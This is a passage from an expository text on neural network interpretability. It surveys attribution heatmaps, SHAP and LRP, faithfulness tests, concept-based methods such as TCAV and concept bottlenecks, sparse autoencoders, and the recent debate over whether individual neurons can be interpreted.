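The philosopher W.V. Quine raised a similar problem about human languages in 1960. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. As *Does Meaning Evolve?* describes it, the linguist guesses that this means "there is a rabbit", tests the guess on later occasions and gradually builds a translation manual. But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a temporary stage in a rabbit's life. *Concept Alignment* (2024) explains that all three translations fit any evidence the linguist could get from the speaker's behaviour. Quine concluded that translation is indeterminate, because rival manuals could fit all the behaviour. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares engineers who study an opaque model to Quine's linguist.

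Quine claims that more observations of the same sort would never let the linguist determine whether the word refers to the rabbit or to its parts. In the horse classifier's case, new evidence did settle the question. "Horse" and "horse or tag" both seemed to fit the classifier's behaviour until researchers edited the photographs, and then only one did.

Quine's linguist can observe only behaviour, while a researcher with full access to a network can read every weight and activation. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) contrasts Quine's approach with that of David Lewis, who allowed an interpreter to use all the physical facts about a person. Nobody has all those facts about a human brain, but researchers can have nearly complete knowledge of an AI system's computation. They can use that knowledge to rule out many accounts that fit a model's decisions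 but not its computation.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that evidence can still only narrow the possibilities to a group that the available interactions can't tell apart. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Editing activations, like using the magnet, leaves a smaller group than observing behaviour alone. But the XOR network still had thousands of competing accounts even when the researchers could inspect and edit all of it.

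Access to a model's internals therefore weakens Quine's argument about what the model computes, but it helps less with what the numbers refer to. Suppose borrowers owe the lender one payment a month. "Missed payments" and "months with a missed payment" would then always be equal, and the formula would multiply the number by 1.5 either way. No experiment on the model could show which one the number stands for. Asking the staff who filled in the records might help, but their answer would be evidence about the lender's office, not the model. Chalmers notes that, on the most popular philosophical theories, what a mental state is about depends partly on its environment. If the same holds for AI systems, an interpreter may need to know where a model's data came from as well as how it computes.

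## Translating into the input: typical examples, heatmaps and feature scores

The model's own input is usually the easiest readable domain to translate into. Some methods construct an input that represents a whole class. Others take one real input and give each of its features an attribution, a score for how much that feature contributed to the output.

### Building a typical example

Activation maximization searches for the input that makes a chosen neuron respond most strongly. For the class "boat", the software starts from some image x and works out how the network's probability for "boat" would change if each pixel were slightly brighter. It then adjusts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the probability, and repeats. Montavon and colleagues call the result a prototype. In the simplest version they describe, the search maximises

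log p(class | x) − λ‖x‖²

The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the class, given the image x. In the second term, ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large pixel values. The resulting prototypes are mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour. The network responds strongly to them, but they often look unnatural.

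With the imaginary lender's formula, for example, the search raises income and lowers missed payments, and no constraint keeps missed payments from falling below zero. For any value of λ, the ideal applicant has minus 1.5 missed payments for every thousand of monthly income. This prototype reflects the model's weights accurately, but no such applicant could exist.

One solution is to replace the penalty with a data model, a second model that has learned from real examples how probable any given input is. The search then maximises

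log p(class | x) + log p(x)

By Bayes' rule, this is the same as looking for the most probable input of that class, as long as both models are accurate. But good data models for images are hard to build, so a third version uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. The search looks for the best code z instead of the best image, and maximises

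log p(class | g(z)) − λ‖z‖²

where g(z) is the image that the generator makes from z. The penalty now favours codes that are typical for the generator, although a typical code doesn't always produce a typical image.

Montavon and colleagues tried all three versions on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network classified every prototype with full certainty, but only the data model and the generator produced sharp, realistic digits.

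The realism comes from the second model, however, and if that model is too strong, the prototype shows what the second model has learned and little about the classifier. Suppose the lender's data model had been trained almost entirely on people with an income of 3, no missed payments and five years at their address. The prototype of an approved applicant would be close to that profile even if the lender changed the classifier's weights. Similarly, a data model trained only on horse pictures without copyright tags could hide the horse classifier's reliance on the tag.

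Montavon and colleagues therefore recommend a weak data model for finding faults, perhaps one that only favours natural colours. They recommend a stronger one for learning about a concept that the network already predicts correctly, because a weak one can lead to prototypes far from any real data. This advice is sensible, but people can only follow it if they know whether the network has learned the concept correctly, which may be what they are using the method to find out.

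Someone who cares about one particular input can add a term that keeps the prototype close to it. But as this term gets stronger, the prototype turns into the input itself and reveals nothing, so it becomes more useful to score the input's features.

### Scoring the features of one input

Sensitivity analysis scores each feature by how strongly the output reacts to a small change in it. If f is the output and x₁, x₂ and so on are the features, the score of feature i is

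Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

where ∂f/∂xᵢ, the gradient for that feature, is the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes. For the lender's score, this gives 1 for income, 2.25 for missed payments and 0.04 for years at the address. Every applicant gets the same three numbers, including people who have never missed a payment.

Taylor decomposition tries to divide up the output itself. It starts from a root point x̃, an input for which the output is zero, and gives each feature the score

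Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

These scores usually leave part of the output unexplained, because the gradient changes between the root point and the input. But in some networks, doubling every input doubles the output. This holds if the neurons only take weighted sums and replace negative results with zero (ReLU), without adding constants. The root point can then be very close to zero, the scores explain the whole output, and each score becomes the gradient times the input, ∂f/∂xᵢ × xᵢ. A feature gets a high score only if it is present and changing it would affect the output.

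Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides up the output, but it works backwards through the network one layer at a time. Montavon and colleagues compare it to electric current, because the amount that enters each neuron must equal the amount that leaves it. In the simplest rule, neuron j in the lower layer receives

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺) × Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the value of neuron j, wⱼₖ⁺ is its weight in neuron k of the layer above, with negative weights set to zero, and Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k. Each neuron passes its relevance down to the neurons that raised its value, in proportion to how much each one raised it.

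A small network is enough to compare the methods. It has two inputs and two intermediate neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
output = 2h₁ + h₂

For the inputs 1 and 2, h₁ is 3, h₂ is 0 and the output is 6. A small increase in either input raises the output at a rate of 2, so the squared sensitivities are both 4. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives relevances of 2 and 4, which add up to the output. LRP produces the same relevances in two steps. It first assigns all 6 units of relevance to h₁, because h₂ contributed nothing, and then divides them between the inputs in the ratio 1 to 2.

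The methods give different results because they measure different things. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output would change if an input changed, which is the same for both inputs. The other two methods measure how much each input contributes to the current output, and the second contributes twice as much as the first.

If the inputs swap places, the two decompositions no longer agree either:

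| Inputs | Output | Squared sensitivity | Gradient × input | LRP, simplest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 4 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 |
| 2 and 1 | 7 | 9 and 1 | 6 and 1 | 5 and 2 |

In the second row, both decompositions add up to 7, so that requirement can't determine which is right. The second input now lowers h₂. The gradient reflects this, but the simplest LRP rule doesn't, because it counts only positive weights.

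LRP can give more stable scores than gradient times input when inputs change slightly. If x₂ is 2 and x₁ moves from just below 2 to just above it, the output stays at about 8, but the gradient-times-input scores for x₁ and x₂ jump from about 4 and 4 to about 6 and 2. The LRP scores stay close to 4 and 4. Montavon and colleagues prefer LRP partly because they want nearly identical inputs to have nearly identical explanations.

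Other LRP rules subtract relevance for negative weights. Montavon and colleagues report that one of these worked well on one image network, while the simplest rule was more stable on a deeper one. They suggest trying more rules if neither gives a satisfactory heatmap, and keeping the one that does best in a test of heatmap quality. The explanation then depends on the test as well as the network.

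### LIME, SHAP and the reference point

LIME and SHAP work with almost any model because they only need to run it on altered inputs. LIME makes many slightly different copies of an input, records the model's output for each one, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The weights of this formula are the explanation. For a photograph, LIME usually hides patches of neighbouring pixels instead of changing single pixels.

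SHAP is based on Shapley values, which economists use to divide a payoff among people who earned it together. It starts from a reference input and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. Each feature's score is the average change it causes across all possible orders. In the small network, with zero as the reference, switching on x₁ first adds 3 to the output, and x₂ then adds 3. In the other order, x₂ adds 4 and x₁ adds 2. The SHAP scores for the inputs 1 and 2 are therefore 2.5 and 3.5, while LRP gives 2 and 4.

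Integrated Gradients also starts from a reference input, but it moves all the features to their actual values together, in a straight line, and adds up the effect of each one along the way. If the reference is a black image, any black pixel in the actual image gets a score of zero, however much it matters that the pixel is black.

The scores depend heavily on the reference. The refused applicant had an income of 2, two missed payments and five years at the same address. Because the lender's formula is linear, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the same scores for it if they use the same reference:

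| Reference | Income | Missed payments | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | +2 | −3 | +1 | 0 |
| A typical applicant (3, 0, 5) | −1 | −3 | 0 | −4 |
| The approved neighbour (3, 2, 5) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Each total is the applicant's score minus the reference's score. All three rows are correct, but income counts in the applicant's favour in the first and against them in the others. The last row shows why the neighbour got a loan and the applicant did not, which is the question Miller's account would lead us to ask.

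The choice of reference can matter in real lending, because US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a US bank's proposal for selecting these reasons with a version of SHAP that uses a fixed reference. It concludes that the purpose of the notices justifies some parts of the procedure but does not settle others. If the imaginary lender used zero as its reference, it could never give low income as a reason for a refusal, because nobody's income is below zero.

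### Networks with random weights

A heatmap can look convincing even when it has little to do with what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the top layer and working down. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. A heatmap that reflects what a network learned should change a great deal in both tests.

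Plain gradients passed the test, and so did Grad-CAM, which highlights regions by combining the last layer of image features according to how strongly each one affects the class. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient backwards, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. In both cases, the heatmaps hardly changed when random weights replaced the trained ones. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without a trained model.

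Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In heatmaps for a picture of a bird, the bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, probably because both methods multiply by the input and so copy some of the picture into the heatmap. But randomisation almost immediately scrambled which pixels counted for the class and which counted against it. Anyone judging these heatmaps by eye could easily have mistaken the random network for the trained one.

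In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), a group that includes Montavon and other developers of LRP objected to using these checks to rank methods. Pure noise does very well in them, because two random heatmaps never resemble each other. The checks also leave the lower layers intact at first. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, randomising the layers above can't make the grass relevant, so a faithful heatmap should still leave it blank. In one common type of network, Binder and colleagues found that the class outputs before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, so the heatmaps ought to be similar too.

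They also mention other replies to the 2018 results. Integrated Gradients passes if the test keeps the signs of the scores, and some methods fail on one task but not on another.

These objections show that a better score in the checks doesn't mean a better heatmap. But a method still fails if its heatmaps stay the same after every layer is randomised, and Binder and colleagues don't dispute that a good method should respond to the weights. As evidence for LRP, they report that it clearly beats several gradient methods when they cover up the highest-scoring parts of a picture and measure how the output changes. Guided Backpropagation also does well in that test, which is a reason to be cautious about the covering test, the randomisation checks, or both.

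### Removing what the heatmap marks

Covering parts of the input is the most common way to measure faithfulness. In what Montavon and colleagues call pixel-flipping, the software removes the patch with the highest heatmap score, records the network's class score, and repeats. A faster drop in the class score indicates a more faithful heatmap. On a network that reads digits, they found that the class score fell faster with LRP heatmaps than with those from sensitivity analysis or simple Taylor decomposition.

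However, software can't remove a pixel from a photograph without putting something in its place, such as black, a blur or random noise. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images and found that the ranking depended heavily on the replacement. They also proved that this happens even with a linear model. Gradient times input is among the best possible methods when features are set to zero, and plain gradients are among the best when noise is added. This is because setting a feature to zero removes its weight times its value from the output, while adding noise changes the output by the weight times the noise, whatever the feature's value was.

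The opposite test starts with a blank image and adds the most important pixels first. It gives more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the score comes from images unlike anything the network saw in training, so the stability is weak evidence that the rankings are right. Another approach is to remove the marked pixels from the training images and train a new network. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), several attribution methods performed about as well as random rankings on an early benchmark of this kind, but later work showed that replacing the removed pixels with a fixed value can distort such results.

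Even with an agreed replacement, there is more than one reasonable thing to measure. Suppose a photograph contains two boats and a heatmap marks only one. If someone keeps just the marked boat, the network still recognises a boat, so the heatmap is sufficient. If they delete the marked boat instead, the network recognises the other one, so the heatmap isn't comprehensive. Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third common measure can each reverse the others' rankings. They argue that the choice of measure should depend on what the explanation is for. That seems right here, since marking one boat is enough for someone who wants to know why the network chose "boat", but not for someone who wants to remove every boat.

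Large comparisons haven't produced a clear winner. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on eight image networks and 1,000 pictures. One standard measure of faithfulness showed no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57), at least with the usual settings and a reduced number of trials. They also ranked the methods by how often the hottest pixel fell within a box around the object. The rankings for different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35, where 1 would mean that the order was always the same. Grad-CAM's hottest pixel fell within the box 98% of the time on an older type of network but only 55% of the time on one of the newer ones, slightly less often than a random point would have.

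### What feature scores can't establish

A positive score can be badly misleading if people read it, as they often do, to mean that more of a feature would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the reference. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

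Two made-up lending models that use only income show the difficulty. In the first, the score equals income in thousands. In the second, the score rises by 4 over the first thousand of income and falls by 2 for every thousand after that. Both models give a score of 2 to an applicant who earns 2 thousand and 0 to one who earns nothing. With zero income as the reference, a complete method must therefore give income a feature score of +2 in both cases. But a pay rise would help the applicant who earns 2 thousand under the first model and hurt them under the second.

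Bilodeau and colleagues show that this kind of construction is always possible if the models are flexible enough, as most neural networks are. For any two ways a model might behave near an input, there are two models, one behaving each way, that have the same attribution. A test based only on the attribution therefore can't be guaranteed to beat a coin toss. For a much simpler family of models, they also prove that the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time on average.

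The theorem covers every model that a network could in principle become, but the methods may work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ordinary networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method's scores to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

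*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) provides similar evidence. The study applied SHAP and Integrated Gradients to a model's internal features, then changed those features directly. The scores correlated modestly with how much each feature mattered (about 0.26 to 0.28) but did not reliably predict the direction of its effect.

A better defence is that SHAP was meant to divide the difference between the model's outputs for an input and a reference among the features, not to predict the effect of a small change. For that purpose, +2 is correct in both lending models. On that view, the mistake lies in how people use the scores. But applicants mostly want to know what they could change, and they can't learn that from SHAP scores.

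Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the input and running the model again instead. This takes little compute for one feature but a lot for many. For ten pixels where a watermark might appear, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect at least 90% of the cases where the watermark mattered, with no false alarms, as long as the output can't change too abruptly.

When features rise and fall together, as applicants' incomes and rents may, two equally accurate models might rely on different ones, so a faithful ranking would differ between the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are related in this way. Methods also disagree about the same model. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a comparison on four real datasets in which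 LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients frequently contradicted each other.

### Where the model looked

Many evaluations check whether a heatmap marks the object that a person would point to. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of each heatmap's total intensity fell exactly on the object. The best combination of method and network scored 60%, compared with 18% for a random heatmap. It is hard to say whether the heatmaps failed, because a network may really use the background. For example, a perfectly faithful heatmap of the horse classifier would score badly on this test whenever it marked the copyright tag.

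A heatmap may not help people judge a network's decision even when it highlights the right area. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. On a set of findings that radiologists had also located, the hottest point of the better network's Grad-CAM heatmap was in the right area 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

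The heatmaps passed the 2018 test with random weights. Chapagai and colleagues then measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest, to see whether this could reveal false alarms. For the network that located findings better, this measure was no better than guessing at the original hospital, while the network's own confidence was a moderately good guide. Combining the two never improved error detection by more than 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

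In Hanoi, 56.6% of that network's alarms were false. Keeping only the more confident half of the alarms reduced this to 42.1%, but keeping the half with heatmaps most concentrated on the chest reduced it only to 50.3%. This measure is crude, and a finer one might do better. But a heatmap could highlight the same patch of lung whether the network had correctly detected a tumour there or mistaken a harmless shadow for one.

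*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows gradient-times-input heatmaps of a handwritten 3, one for each of several digits that the network could have chosen. The 3 is plainly visible in all of them, so the heatmap for a wrong answer marks much the same strokes as the heatmap for the right one.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not which features in those parts mattered. The copyright tag was an unusually easy case because its position in the corner was enough to reveal that the classifier relied on it. If a heatmap marks a horse's flank, the network could be responding to the outline, the colour or the texture of the coat, and the heatmap can't separate them because all three are in the same pixels.

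## Translating into named concepts

People usually explain why an animal is a zebra by mentioning its stripes. The concept "striped" applies to zebras of any size in any part of a picture, while the same pixel may show a flank in one photograph and grass in the next. Named concepts can also separate colour from texture, which heatmaps can't.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested how much people can learn from heatmaps alone. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption at the bottom that was sometimes wrong. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to find out whether it relied more on the picture or the caption. Fifty people studied heatmaps for these networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing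 would give 50%, and they were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones.

Kim and colleagues define an interpretation as a function from the space of the model's numbers, such as pixel values and activations, to the space of concepts that people use. Their definition is close to Montavon and colleagues', and its readable domain consists of named concepts.

### Testing for a concept that a person supplies

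Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" class. In Kim and colleagues' method, the analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs them through the network and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

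The next step measures how the class score would change if the activation moved slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activation for picture x, h is the rest of the network, which computes the class score from the activation, and ∇h is the list of gradients, one for each neuron. S(x), the directional derivative, resembles the gradients in sensitivity analysis, but it measures how the class score responds to a small change toward the concept instead of a change in a pixel. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the fraction of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive.

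In the rival lender's network, the score is the first intermediate neuron's value minus the second's, so the gradient is (1, −1). Suppose an analyst uses the records of people who have asked a debt charity for help and gets the concept vector (−0.6, 0.8). The directional derivative is −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4, so moving towards this concept lowers the score. Because the output neuron is linear, the derivative is the same for every applicant, and the TCAV score for "approve" is 0. In a deeper network the gradient varies between inputs, which is why TCAV counts how many inputs have a positive derivative.

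The TCAV score does not measure the size of the effect. If stripes raise the zebra score in 90 pictures out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.9 whether they raise it a little or a lot. Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard a concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test removed an apparent influence of "dotted" on the zebra class in one layer.

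On the networks with captions, the TCAV scores closely matched what each network relied on. TCAV also showed that a widely used image network associated "female" with aprons. In a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, TCAV showed that a type of aneurysm typical of a higher grade counted towards grade 1. The model did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2, and a doctor who saw the result wanted it to give the aneurysms less weight.

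But the analyst chooses the name, and the vector may not match it. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, show that a vector labelled "striped" may also represent "red", or may represent only stripes on one side of the picture. Vectors for the same concept at different layers can also affect the output differently. When they re-examined a skin cancer study, entangled concepts made the results impossible to interpret, and the choice of contrasting pictures substantially changed what a vector meant. They recommend testing several layers and checking related concepts against each other, which would catch some of these errors.

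The method also can't find a concept that nobody thinks to test. An analyst studying the horse classifier would probably have tried "mane" and "saddle" long before "copyright tag".

### Building the model around concepts

Developers can avoid searching for concepts by making every decision pass through them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a model into two parts:

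prediction = f(g(x))

The first part of the model, g, turns the input x into one value for each named concept. The second part, f, computes the answer from those values alone. One model of this kind graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. Another identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

The paper compares three ways of training f and g. The independent version trains f on the true concept values, the sequential version trains f on g's predictions, and the joint version trains f and g together.

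| Model | Typical error in knee grade (scale 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy on the knees, but it reduced accuracy on the birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. When the researchers pasted the birds onto misleading backgrounds, the bottleneck models made fewer errors, getting 48% to 50% wrong compared with 63% for the standard network.

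A bottleneck also lets people correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, they can change the model's value for bone spurs and get a new grade. Correcting two concepts for each X-ray reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The same procedure produces counterfactual explanations of what would have changed the decision, for example that a wider joint space would have led to a milder grade. Because only the value inside the model changes, this doesn't establish what would happen to a real knee.

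Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the bird attributes from the standard network with linear classifiers. These got 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. A network trained only on species apparently doesn't represent every attribute that birdwatchers use, or at least not in a form that a linear classifier can recover. But bottleneck models need training data in which someone has labeled the concepts, and the bird labels were simplified. If most crows were labeled as having black wings, for example, then all crows were.

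The concept predictor can still be opaque. A clinician may understand how "anxiety" affects a prediction without knowing what the model counts as anxiety. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) instead defines each concept by a visible list of medical record codes. The software proposes codes, and the user accepts or rejects them. A user might accept "generalized anxiety" as part of "anxiety" but reject "other insomnia", even if including it would improve the predictions.

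### What a concept score can carry besides the concept

A bottleneck model outputs each concept as a score, and the score can contain information beyond the concept it is named after, which researchers call leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated an extreme case in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a model to predict whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and removed every four and five from the data. The correct value of both concepts was always "no", so the model should have done no better than 50%, but it got 69% right.

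This was possible because the scores weren't exactly zero. A digit that looks a little like a four gets a slightly higher score than one that looks nothing like it, and those differences help reveal which digit it is. The concept predictor had been trained before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so leakage doesn't require the two parts to be trained together.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the condition for this kind of leakage as

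I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Ĉ is the model's representation of a concept, C is the concept's true value and Y is the answer. In the digit experiment, the right-hand side was zero.

Leakage can mislead someone who reads the model's weights. In an example from Mahinpei and colleagues, a concept score for increased tremors predicts Parkinson's disease well. This wouldn't prove that tremors and the disease are closely related in the data, because the score might also contain other information about the patient. Rounding each score to yes or no leaves much less room for extra information, but the researchers found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a surprising amount about the input.

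Leakage persists in newer models. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for it by shuffling the concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance if nothing leaks. The paper's proposed model showed no sign of leakage, but an earlier design that doesn't use human concept labels leaked strongly.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. If nobody has labelled "scales", a strict bottleneck may be unable to recognise reptiles. He gave a bird model only 22 concepts but added 500 unnamed values. He also trained it to give the right answer when someone had corrected all the named concepts. It identified 73.3% of the birds, against 47.6% for a strict bottleneck, and still responded well to corrections. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five largest weights, about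 as many as two strict models trained separately.

This is a good argument for using such a model when accuracy matters, and it shows that corrections can still be useful despite leakage. It is less convincing as a defence of the explanation. Much of the extra accuracy presumably comes from the 500 unnamed values, and comparing the five largest weights could miss the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones. A birdwatcher who reads the 22 concepts should know that they are only a partial explanation.

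### Naming units after training

Researchers can also start with the units of a finished network, such as its neurons, and look for a name for each. In *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), the names come from a collection of pictures in which people have marked the pixels that show each of more than a thousand objects, parts, materials, textures and so on. The software takes the places where a neuron responds most strongly (the top 0.5%) and compares them with the pixels for each concept:

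score = pixels in both areas / pixels in either area

The neuron gets the name of the concept with the highest score, as long as that score is above 0.04. This is a low threshold, since an overlap of about 8% is enough if the two areas are the same size. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of named neurons but not the ranking of networks.

People who looked at a neuron's strongest responses accepted 71% of the automatic names in the last layer tested, and 91% of the names people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human-written names but only 37% of the automatic ones, because the collection had too few names for simple patterns. The method can't name a concept that is missing from its collection, and *CoSy* (2024) points out that it gives each neuron only one concept.

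Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual neurons were more meaningful than other directions in the space of activations. They mixed the 256 neurons of one layer together with a random rotation, which a following layer could undo without changing any decision. The number of distinct concepts they found fell by 80%. If every direction had been equally meaningful, the number should have stayed about the same.

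Even so, many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate these concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes an activation x and computes, in its simplest form,

z = ReLU(Wx + b)
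x̂ = Dz

Training adjusts W, b and D so that x̂ is close to x while most entries of z are zero. Each entry of z is called a feature, and researchers hope each will correspond to one concept. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) studied autoencoders with up to 131,000 features per layer, fewer than 60 of them active at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

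By January 2025, researchers had good reason to doubt that these features were the network's real parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews tests that replaced a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. With a 16-million-feature autoencoder, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4, so the features had left out something important to its predictions.

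Training an autoencoder to use few active features can also distort the concepts. The autoencoder may learn one feature for words that begin with "e" and another for "elephant", and the first then stops responding to "elephant" because training favors one active feature over two. The learned features also depend on the training text. Autoencoders trained on general text lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had one.

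### Labels written by language models

People can't read examples for millions of features, so researchers use language models to do it. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 passages in which a neuron was active and asked for a short description of the neuron. They then gave GPT-4 only the description and asked it to predict the neuron's activity for each piece of a text. They scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and real values, called the simulation score.

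Paulo and colleagues show a language model 40 short passages for each feature and estimate a cost of $200 per million features. They prefer a simpler test called detection, in which the scorer reads the label and a passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In a related test called fuzzing, the scorer sees a passage with some words marked and judges whether those words activate the feature. A label that names the right words but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

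The choice of example passages affects the label. If the model sees only the strongest examples, it tends to write a precise label that misses the weaker ones. If the examples cover the whole range, the label may become too vague to mean much.

High scores also don't guarantee that labels are accurate in other ways. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the GPT-4 labels from Bills and colleagues by checking whether each neuron responded to all and only the texts its label described and had the effect on the model that the label implied. Even the most confident labels had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy".

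### The dispute over ordinary neurons

In 2023, single neurons in language models seemed almost impossible to interpret. Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small model from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. Bills and colleagues could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons they studied, by their most generous measure. In an earlier abstract for *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo and colleagues reported that autoencoder features were much more interpretable than neurons. The later abstract omits this claim.

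Newer work disputes this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons were as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the early evidence for superposition. He started the 2023 project at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. He thinks most neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs began with one job and added others related to it. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

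In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, reported a larger set of tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, and used AI agents to write a description of each neuron.

| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues | GPT-4 with activations rebuilt from autoencoder features | As good as a model with 10% of the training compute |
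| Cammarata | Neuron extremes with one main job, in Qwen3-32B | About 90%, with 2–4% not understood |
| Tigges and colleagues | Increase in prediction error after removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations | 2.9% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Accuracy in predicting from a description whether a neuron fires, compared with random text | 95% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Share of the repairable damage from removing a neuron that simulated strong firings undo | 73% |

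The two sides measured different things, so these results don't settle which units are better. The autoencoder test measures whether a set of features can replace the whole activation, while Cammarata's figure depends on judgements about what counts as one job. He calls it preliminary and warns that it changes with how many weak firings are included. The Goodfire results make the 2023 picture look much too pessimistic for strong firings in current models, but they are weaker evidence that researchers can do without autoencoders. Goodfire has retired its autoencoder interface for Llama 3, but Neuronpedia, a public library of model features, lists autoencoders for recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

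### Does predicting a unit make its label right?

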